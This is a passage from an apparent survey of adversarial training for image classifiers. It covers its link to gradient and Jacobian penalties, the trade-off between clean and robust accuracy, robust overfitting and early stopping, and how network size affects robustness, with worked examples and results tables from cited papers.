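To first order, adversarial training penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input at each training image. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of where in input space they affect the output, this penalty acts only near the training data. It also weakens as the network becomes nearly certain of the correct label, because the cross-entropy loss is almost flat there.

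The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, even for the linear classifier in the first example, where the gradient's L1 norm is 0.417. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.169, close to the true 0.176. With ε = 0.7, it predicts 0.419, well below the true 0.943, because the logistic loss curves upwards as the margin falls. FGSM still finds the worst input in that case, so training on FGSM examples is not the same as penalising the gradient.

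In a network, curvature can also change which direction raises the loss most, and then FGSM fails too. For example, dropping the linear terms from the earlier two-pixel loss, a + b − 3ab, leaves −3ab. The gradient at the original image is then zero, and so is the gradient penalty, but moving the pixels by ε in opposite directions still raises the loss by 3ε². An iterative attack can find this perturbation, so training on its examples penalises a weakness that can't be detected from the gradient at the original image.

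Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found an exact equivalence for networks under restrictive conditions. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that around almost every image there is a region where the output scores are a linear function of the pixels. In that region a matrix J, the Jacobian, converts a change in the pixels into a change in the scores. The operator norm of J is the largest change in the scores that a pixel change of size 1 can produce. Roth and colleagues proved that training against PGD is equivalent to penalising this norm if three conditions hold:

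- The whole set of permitted images lies within one linear region.
- The attack measures its success by how far the scores move, not by the cross-entropy loss.
- The attack's steps are so large that each one replaces the previous direction completely.

Under these conditions, PGD becomes the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Suppose a network has two inputs and two output scores, and that changing the inputs by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the scores by (3δ₁, 2δ₂). With an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging direction is (1, 0), which the network stretches by a factor of 3. An attack that starts in the direction (0.6, 0.8) begins with a stretch of 2.41. Each step sends the direction forward through the network and back, which multiplies its two components by 9 and 4, and then rescales it to length 1. The stretch rises to 2.78 after one step, 2.95 after two and 2.99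 after three.

Roth and colleagues use this to explain why gradient penalties and one-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks. Both correspond to a single round of the power method, which may end far from the most damaging direction. The explanation applies even where the network's scores are exactly linear in the pixels, because an attack that can move several scores at once may still need several steps to find the best combination.

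They tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10, where its conditions hold only approximately. They compared PGD training with a direct penalty on the Jacobian at each training image, and set the penalty's strength so that both networks had the same clean accuracy. The two networks were about equally robust to ten-step PGD. A more common penalty, which limits the spectral norm of each layer's weights separately, gave almost no robustness.

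The penalty on the weights is weaker because it controls an upper bound on the network's sensitivity everywhere, including where there are no images. A good robust classifier should be nearly constant around the images of each class and change sharply in between. The weight penalty discourages those sharp changes, whereas adversarial training mostly does not. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but not around random inputs.

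A third description applies to classifiers with two classes and does not require a linear model. If we count errors instead of measuring a smooth loss, the error rate under attack is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the other class's region. Those inputs form a strip along the decision boundary. A long, winding boundary has more inputs in its strip than a short, smooth one, so attacks cause more errors. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on this view, in which adversarial training adds a penalty on the length of the boundary. The measure of length is "nonlocal" because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary, not just on the boundary itself.

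### What gradient descent contributes

Several sets of weights may achieve the same low loss, and the training algorithm affects which one training produces. Researchers call this effect implicit bias. Theory about it in adversarial training is mostly limited to linear models.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed linear regression against an ℓ2 attacker, with normally distributed inputs and very many dimensions. Training follows nearly the same path as ridge regression, but with a learning rate and a penalty that change over time. Both depend on the ratio q of the length of the weights to the typical size of the errors. The effective ridge penalty is

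λ = (ε² + kε/q) / (1 + kεq), with k = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.80 when q = 0.1, 0.083 when q = 1 and 0.010 when q = 10. Adversarial training therefore regularises strongly while the errors are large and less as the fit improves, much as it does in logistic regression. If q settles, the final weights are those of ordinary ridge regression with the final value of λ. Sabelli's model is trained on a new example at every step, so it has no fixed training set to overfit. The result describes how the attack shrinks the weights but does not measure any gain on new data.

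For classification, the main results concern logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. Such a classifier leaves every example further from the decision boundary than the attack budget, so the penalty never stops the weights from growing, and the results describe the direction in which they grow. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) studied this direction for very small training steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that with any constant step size, the weights turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin under attack, whereas ordinary training turns them towards the direction with the largest margin on clean data.

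One of their examples has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The direction with the largest clean margin is about (0.89, 0.45), which uses both features. The direction with the largest worst-case margin is (1, 0). The second feature is only 0.25 in the first input, so the attacker can erase it there, and adversarial training gives it zero weight.

The weights turn towards their final direction very slowly. In this example, their distance from it after t steps approaches ln(ln t)/ln t, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Real training stops long before that, so the final direction is only a rough guide to the model a developer would get.

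Larger steps also help less than they do in ordinary training. In ordinary logistic regression, a suitably large constant step size makes the loss fall faster, and the loss eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice showed that neither is guaranteed in adversarial training. For any number of steps T above a minimum that depends on the attack budget, they constructed a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed level after T steps, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also increases infinitely often.

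The dataset contains one example with one large feature and many features smaller than the budget. The best weight for each small feature is zero, but the L1 norm has a kink there, so gradient descent keeps stepping back and forth across zero. The construction is extreme, since it needs 16T⁴ small features for T steps, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps. The loss does eventually approach zero on any fixed dataset that is separable under attack.

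Feng and Paudice have experiments but no comparable theorem for neural networks. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. When they trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with full gradient descent, sharpness usually rose to about 2 divided by the step size and then hovered there. Under adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and drifted downwards. They saw this pattern in four kinds of network and under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Small random changes to the images did not produce the pattern.

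A toy model with two weights, u and v, suggests how an attacker could cause the decline. The model's loss is zero whenever the product uv is zero. Ordinary training can therefore stop at u = 0 with a large v, where the loss is sharply curved because a small change in u has a large effect. An attacker who can shift u slightly raises the loss there, so only solutions with v = 0 minimise the worst-case loss. From the usual starting points, gradient descent reaches one of these solutions with low sharpness. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism operates in real networks.

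## Does adversarial training reduce overfitting, and what does it cost in ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training can lower ordinary test error when a network would otherwise overfit, as it did on MNIST in 2014. On harder image datasets it usually lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Adversarially trained networks also overfit in their robustness, since after a certain point further training makes them more robust on their training images but less robust on new ones.

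### An improvement on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a maxout network's error rate on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84% by adding FGSM examples to its training. The network had 240 hidden units per layer, each of which output the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. It already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. The improvement amounts to ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, which could be partly luck.

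A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, benefited more. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. The extra units therefore raised the error rate under ordinary training but lowered it under adversarial training, as expected if adversarial training acts as a regulariser.

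Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for stopping training. The original maxout experiment stopped once the error on held-out validation images had not fallen for 100 epochs. Under adversarial training this error became almost flat, but the error on adversarial versions of the same images did not. The researchers therefore used the adversarial error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained the network on all 60,000 training images. Some of the improvement may come from this change.

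### A small loss on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the regularising effect seen on MNIST could also explain why the clean accuracy of their 2016 ImageNet network fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Overfitting is the main problem on a small dataset, so a regulariser helps. ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so a regulariser could add more error than it prevented. They therefore recommended adversarial training only for networks that overfit or need protection from attacks.

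One of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. Inception v3 normally also uses dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. If the adversarially trained network had been over-regularised, removing some of these regularisers should have raised its clean accuracy. Disabling dropout, label smoothing or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay lowered accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

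Varying the amount of training data tests the regularisation account more directly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few MNIST images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, but the benefit shrank as they added images and then became a loss. The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10 and a restricted ImageNet. This pattern supports the regularisation account because networks overfit most when they have little data.

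### AdvProp turns the cost into a gain

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet comes from batch normalisation layers processing clean and adversarial images together. Xie and Yuille had already shown that this mixing can destroy robustness. Their new method, AdvProp, addresses the mixing's effect on clean accuracy.

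AdvProp trains on every image twice, once clean and once after a PGD attack, and adds the two losses. Clean images pass through the main normalisation layers and attacked images through a second set, but both use the same weights everywhere else. After training, the developer discards the second set, so the finished network is no larger than one trained normally.

The table compares three ways of training on ImageNet, with a five-step attack and a budget of 4 pixel levels. EfficientNet networks range from B0, with about 5 million parameters, to much larger versions such as B7. The number in a ResNet's name is its depth.

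| Network | Ordinary training | Clean and adversarial, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Separate normalisation removed most or all of the loss in ordinary accuracy, so regularisation cannot explain all of that loss. Capacity also mattered. With the best attack strength for each network, AdvProp raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for EfficientNets smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4. The smallest network did best with a one-step attack of 1 level, which raised its accuracy to 77.6%, whereas B7 did best with stronger attacks. This fits the underfitting explanation, because a small network has less capacity left for difficult examples.

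EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points of accuracy even with shared normalisation, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had seen a loss. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger network and smaller perturbations, 4 pixel levels instead of up to 16. The ResNets trained with the same attack lost accuracy even at 200 layers, so architecture also matters, though Xie and colleagues did not explain why.

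AdvProp is meant to improve ordinary recognition, not to defend against attacks, and it helped most on unusual images. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. The method needs much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the computing budget for ordinary training allows only 15 epochs of AdvProp with a five-step attack, and that accuracy then falls sharply to 66.8%.

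### The case that robustness must cost accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks generally lose clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues argue that on some data no training method could avoid this. Their argument uses a classification task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

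Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so that the average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same budget barely affects it.

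A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. One that also uses the weak features can be more accurate on clean inputs, but only by giving up robustness. After the attack, a +1 example with a correct strong feature looks just like an unaltered −1 example with a wrong one, so a classifier must give them the same label. If that label is +1, the attacked example counts as correct and the unaltered one as an error. Attacked examples of this kind make up 95% of their class and the unaltered ones 5% of theirs, a ratio of 19 to 1. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem follows from this:

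robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the task.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such an attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the example above, a typical input with a strong feature of +1 and weak features averaging −0.03 is about three million times more likely to have the label −1 than +1. The attack has therefore changed the most probable label, whereas the budgets for image attacks are meant to leave the label unchanged. The paper acknowledges that its objection depends on how one defines an adversarial example.

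*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error rate. The same objection applies, since the attacker moves the input to a place where the other label is correct.

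Their training method, TRADES, makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy adjustable by adding two losses:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) its output for an attacked version. The first loss rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, even when the original prediction was wrong. The developer chooses the weight 1/λ. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step attack, Zhang and colleagues found:

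| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 and loses 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights. These results come from one method on particular networks, so a better method might not have the same trade-off.

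### Limited data as the cause

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy on images to limited training data and reject the idea that it is inherent. People recognise photographs accurately and do not notice the changes an attacker is allowed to make, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Large networks also have enough capacity to fit even random labels.

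They use linear regression to show how extra examples can make a model worse even when every target is correct. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the one with the smallest norm is (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The weights with the smallest norm that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

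The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second has moved away from its own. Which model is better on new data depends on how much each input varies. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and both average zero, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. With enough different examples, only the true weights would fit them all, and this extra error would disappear.

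Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. This seems to be the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues saw, but both could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues in which the loss of clean accuracy from training against a weak attacker first grows with more data, then shrinks to nothing. Min and colleagues tested this only in simulations.

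Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then runs adversarial training on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra images with a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack.

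| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which a fixed trade-off between them would not allow. But the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy was still 4.6 points lower than that of an ordinary network also trained on the extra images.

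The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against small rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under those attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the distances between images. In standard datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could be both accurate and robust to the permitted changes. The paper therefore calls the trade-off "not intrinsic" and looks for the cause in current training methods. However, the available data may not be enough to find such a classifier, even if it exists.

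### How large the cost is in practice

Papers on robust networks often omit the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel supplied this comparison in 2026 for all 186 defended networks in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the defended networks lost on average, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Defended networks | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
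|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 |

Bunzel found a match for 184 of the networks, but 94 of these matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compared a WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8. Using only exact matches changes the range of average losses from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0 points. The CIFAR-100 figure changes most and is based on only ten exact matches.

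Even an exact match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and code collections, so the two networks may differ in their training data and other settings. For ImageNet, the ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe. Newer recipes for the same architectures are more accurate, so using the older one makes the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller.

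The 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 trailed the best ordinary classifier by an average of 12.0 points in ordinary accuracy, but the ten most robust trailed it by an average of only 5.9. Better methods and more data can evidently improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy, even if any one method involves a trade-off between them.

### Robust overfitting

When training continues after an ordinary network has fitted its training data, the network usually keeps improving on test images, or at least does not get much worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarially trained networks. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150.

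Shortly after the first reduction, the network's error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose, and by the end of training it was 51.4%, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. They found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust error, lowest | Robust error, final | Clean error at lowest robust error | Clean error, final |
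|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so a developer who tracked only clean error would have kept training. The ImageNet result comes from training a published network further, and it varied a lot between epochs.

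In robust overfitting, a network resists attacks on its training images but not the same attacks on new images. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a stronger attack succeeds even on training images. One-step training can lead to robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. When the step was small enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

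### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest robust error, which made ordinary PGD training competitive with newer methods. With the architecture and 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, early-stopped PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% they reported for TRADES. With a slightly stronger attack, Rice and colleagues measured 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

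TRADES also relied on early stopping, as its published code ended training one epoch after the first learning-rate reduction. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its robust error reached 50.6%. Much of its apparent advantage over PGD training therefore came from stopping early. These tests used PGD attacks, so differences of a point or two might change under AutoAttack.

Using test images to choose the best epoch would make the result look too good. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an 18-layer network and set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. The network's robust error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they got when they used the test images to choose.

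Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed out the rise in robust error but did not prevent it, and the best epoch was worse than with a sudden drop.

### Does a wider network overfit more?

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer WideResNets with widths of up to 20 times the basic width. Doubling the usual width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The rise from best to final error shrank slightly, from 8.2 points to 7.0, whereas it should have grown if robust overfitting came from having too many parameters.

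As the network grew wider, robust error at the end of training fell, rose, and then fell again beyond a width of about 5, a pattern called double descent. The lowest robust error reached during training kept falling with width. More capacity and longer training both let a network fit its training data more closely, but only longer training made it less robust on new images.

### Why robust learning needs more data

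One explanation is that 50,000 images are enough to learn ordinary classification but not robust classification. Schmidt et al. (2018) argued that robust learning needs more data, and both Tsipras et al. and Rice et al. cite this finding.

A variation on the weak-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 1 and, this time, a mean of 0.2 times the label. A simple way to train a linear classifier is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average as the weights. The table gives the classifier's approximate accuracy when the attacker may change each feature by 0.1.

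| Training examples | Average clean margin | Margin lost to the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 814 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 400 | 301 | over 99.9% | about 99% |
| 100 | 400 | 202 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly random noise. The noise hardly affects clean accuracy because its effects on different features cancel out. But an attacker can push each feature against the sign of its weight, so every random error in the weights adds to the damage. Averaging over more examples removes these errors. A good robust classifier exists in this setting, but finding it takes more data.

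Rice and colleagues' comparison of remedies for overfitting fits this account. They trained the 18-layer network with several standard methods, including cutout, which hides a random square of each image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method added to PGD training | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
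| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly beat early stopping alone, and they had to be combined with early stopping because robust error swung by up to ten points between epochs. Weight decay was no better than early stopping. When Rice and colleagues made it strong enough to close the gap between training and test error, the network underfitted and its robust test error was worse. An adversarially trained network therefore still needs regularisation, but the usual regularisers provide little benefit beyond that of early stopping.

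### Memorisation and features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that, after its best epoch, an adversarially trained network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise its score for "lorry" when the picture shows a car.

Early in training, the loss on attacked images is high and any useful feature reduces it. Once the loss is low, the extra score for "lorry" makes up a noticeable part of the remaining loss, because the label gives the wrong classes a probability of exactly zero. The network can lower its training loss further by relying on features unique to cars, such as the shape of the roof, but an attacker then has fewer features to disrupt. The network also memorises individual training images and their adversarial versions,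 which lowers training loss without improving performance on new images.

To test this, the researchers measured how similarly features contribute to the scores of different classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until the most robust epoch, the 108th, and then fell sharply. The fall was larger for larger perturbation budgets, which also cause more robust overfitting. A budget of 2/255 caused little overfitting. This is a correlation, so losing shared features could be a symptom of overfitting instead of its cause.

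If hard labels drive out shared features, one remedy is to use softer labels, which should preserve them. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies probabilities for all the classes, so the label for a picture of a car might give a small probability to lorry. The paper cites a result in which this kind of training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. With this training, the similarity between classes hardly changed between the best epoch and the last. Other researchers have blamed robust overfitting on label errors or on variation in loss between training images. They have tried to prevent it with more data augmentation or with penalties that favour weights around which the loss is flat.

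### When overfitting is harmful and when it is not

Theoretical work gives one reason adversarial training might need extra regularisation. In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) studied a model that fits a smooth function to numerical targets, with a penalty on the function's complexity. When the penalty is very small compared with the square of the attack size, adversarial training produces a function that passes through the training targets and is nearly flat at each training input.

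Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary fitting can recover the line. A function that fits the same three points but is flat at each of them has to rise more steeply in between, so its slope must exceed 1 somewhere. A typical smooth curve like this has a maximum slope of 1.5. It is less sensitive than the line at the training inputs but more sensitive at some inputs between them, which is a simple form of robust overfitting.

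In the cases Zhang and Li analysed, adversarial training gave larger errors on new data than ordinary fitting when there was too little regularisation, but smaller errors with a suitable penalty. They suggest that early stopping helps networks in the same way. Their results are for very small attacks, and their model approximates a neural network only when the network is extremely wide.

Under other conditions, a network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal that determines the label, and the rest contain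 random noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack is small enough relative to the signal, then after training

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the attack budget for each patch, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal and C is a constant. If C · d · SNR² is 20, the bound is about two in a billion with no attack, 0.7% when τ is half of ‖μ‖, and 82% when τ is nine tenths of ‖μ‖.

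The proof covers three ranges of attack size. Under small attacks, training works much as it does on clean data. Under moderate attacks, the network fails to learn which patches matter and gives them all nearly equal attention. It then behaves like a linear model, and overfitting is still harmless if the signal is stronger or there are more training examples. Under large attacks, the error on new data becomes substantial.

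Earlier proofs showed that overfitting can be harmless in adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks. By contrast, a 2024 analysis by Hao and Zhang found that in regression with noisy data, fitting the noise makes a model more sensitive to attacks. Label noise may explain part of the difference, since the transformer proof assumes that every label is correct.

The proof also requires the number of values in a patch to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that square is 2.5 billion, but an entire image has 3,072 values. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the harmful overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured on real photographs.

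## What happens to robustness when the network is made larger?

Adversarially trained networks usually become more robust as they grow, but the gains are modest once a network is reasonably large. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parameters about sevenfold has raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three percentage points. Very small networks may learn nothing from PGD training. A larger network can be no more robust than a smaller one if it keeps the smaller one's training settings or has its extra parameters in the wrong layers.

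### Inception v3 with more or fewer filters

In their 2016 ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues changed only the width of Inception v3, multiplying the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Parameters grow roughly with the square of the width, so the largest network had about sixteen times as many as the smallest. At each size, they trained one network on clean images only and another partly on one-step least-likely-class adversarial examples.

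Clean accuracy rose with size in every experiment. A larger network might therefore classify more attacked images correctly just because it was better at recognising images. To allow for this, they measured robustness as

accuracy on adversarial images ÷ accuracy on clean images

The ratio of accuracy on adversarial examples to accuracy on clean examples is 1 if the attack does no damage. Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate network size, possibly because the largest networks overfitted. With adversarial training, the ratio under one-step attacks kept rising up to the largest size that could be trained, and came close to 1. Under iterative attacks, it also tended to rise with size, with some exceptions, but never came close to 1.

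The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy can mislead as a measure of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues point out that label leaking can push it above 1, and it is also high whenever the attack is weak. These networks had trained on one-step adversarial examples, which can mask gradients, so a ratio near 1 under one-step attacks does not show that they were robust. The ratio also ignores how accurate a network is, so a classifier that gives every image the same label scores exactly 1.

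Kurakin and colleagues also made the network deeper by adding two blocks of layers. Adversarial training lowered the deeper network's clean accuracy from 78.7% to 78.1%, a loss of 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 points for the original. The 0.2-point difference between these losses is weak evidence, because it is about one standard error for an accuracy measured on 50,000 images. With a budget of 2, accuracy under the one-step attack was 75.4% for the deeper network and 73.5% for the original.

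### PGD training at different sizes

Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, so their networks are better evidence of how size affects robustness to iterative attacks. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units. They doubled all three numbers four times, to 32, 64 and 1,024, and trained a network at each size with a budget of 0.3. The loss on adversarial training examples fell as the networks grew.

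After PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training at the same size produced an accurate classifier. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network with so little capacity has to sacrifice accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness.

Adversarial training can lead a small network to give the same output for every image. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise that loss because the output does not depend on the image. A small network might be able to separate the digits only with boundaries so close to the images that the attacker can nearly always cross them. If it gives the true label a probability of 1% under attack, its loss is 4.6. The constant output is then better under the min-max objective, even if the other network would be 97% accurate on clean images.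 Learning to separate the digits gives a lower loss than the constant output only if the network can keep its boundaries far enough from enough of the images that the attacker cannot cross them.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a basic residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. The perturbation budget was 8. The last column gives the loss on the examples used in training.

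| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Basic | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Basic | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Basic | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

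FGSM training left both the basic and the wide network with no robustness to PGD. With PGD training, the wide network's clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher than the basic network's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the basic network and 7.9 points in the wide one.

The training loss fell by a factor of about 50, so the wide network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly. Little of that improvement carried over to new images. This looks like the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described three years later, and early stopping might have revealed a larger benefit from width.

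These figures also show the weakness of the 2016 ratio. The ratio is 0.55 for the basic PGD-trained network and 0.52 for the wide one. By that measure the wide network is less robust, although it classifies more attacked images correctly.

Mądry and colleagues also found that transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples generated on another network, did less damage to larger networks. As capacity grew, the gradients of the source and target networks became less alike.

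### Greater depth on ImageNet

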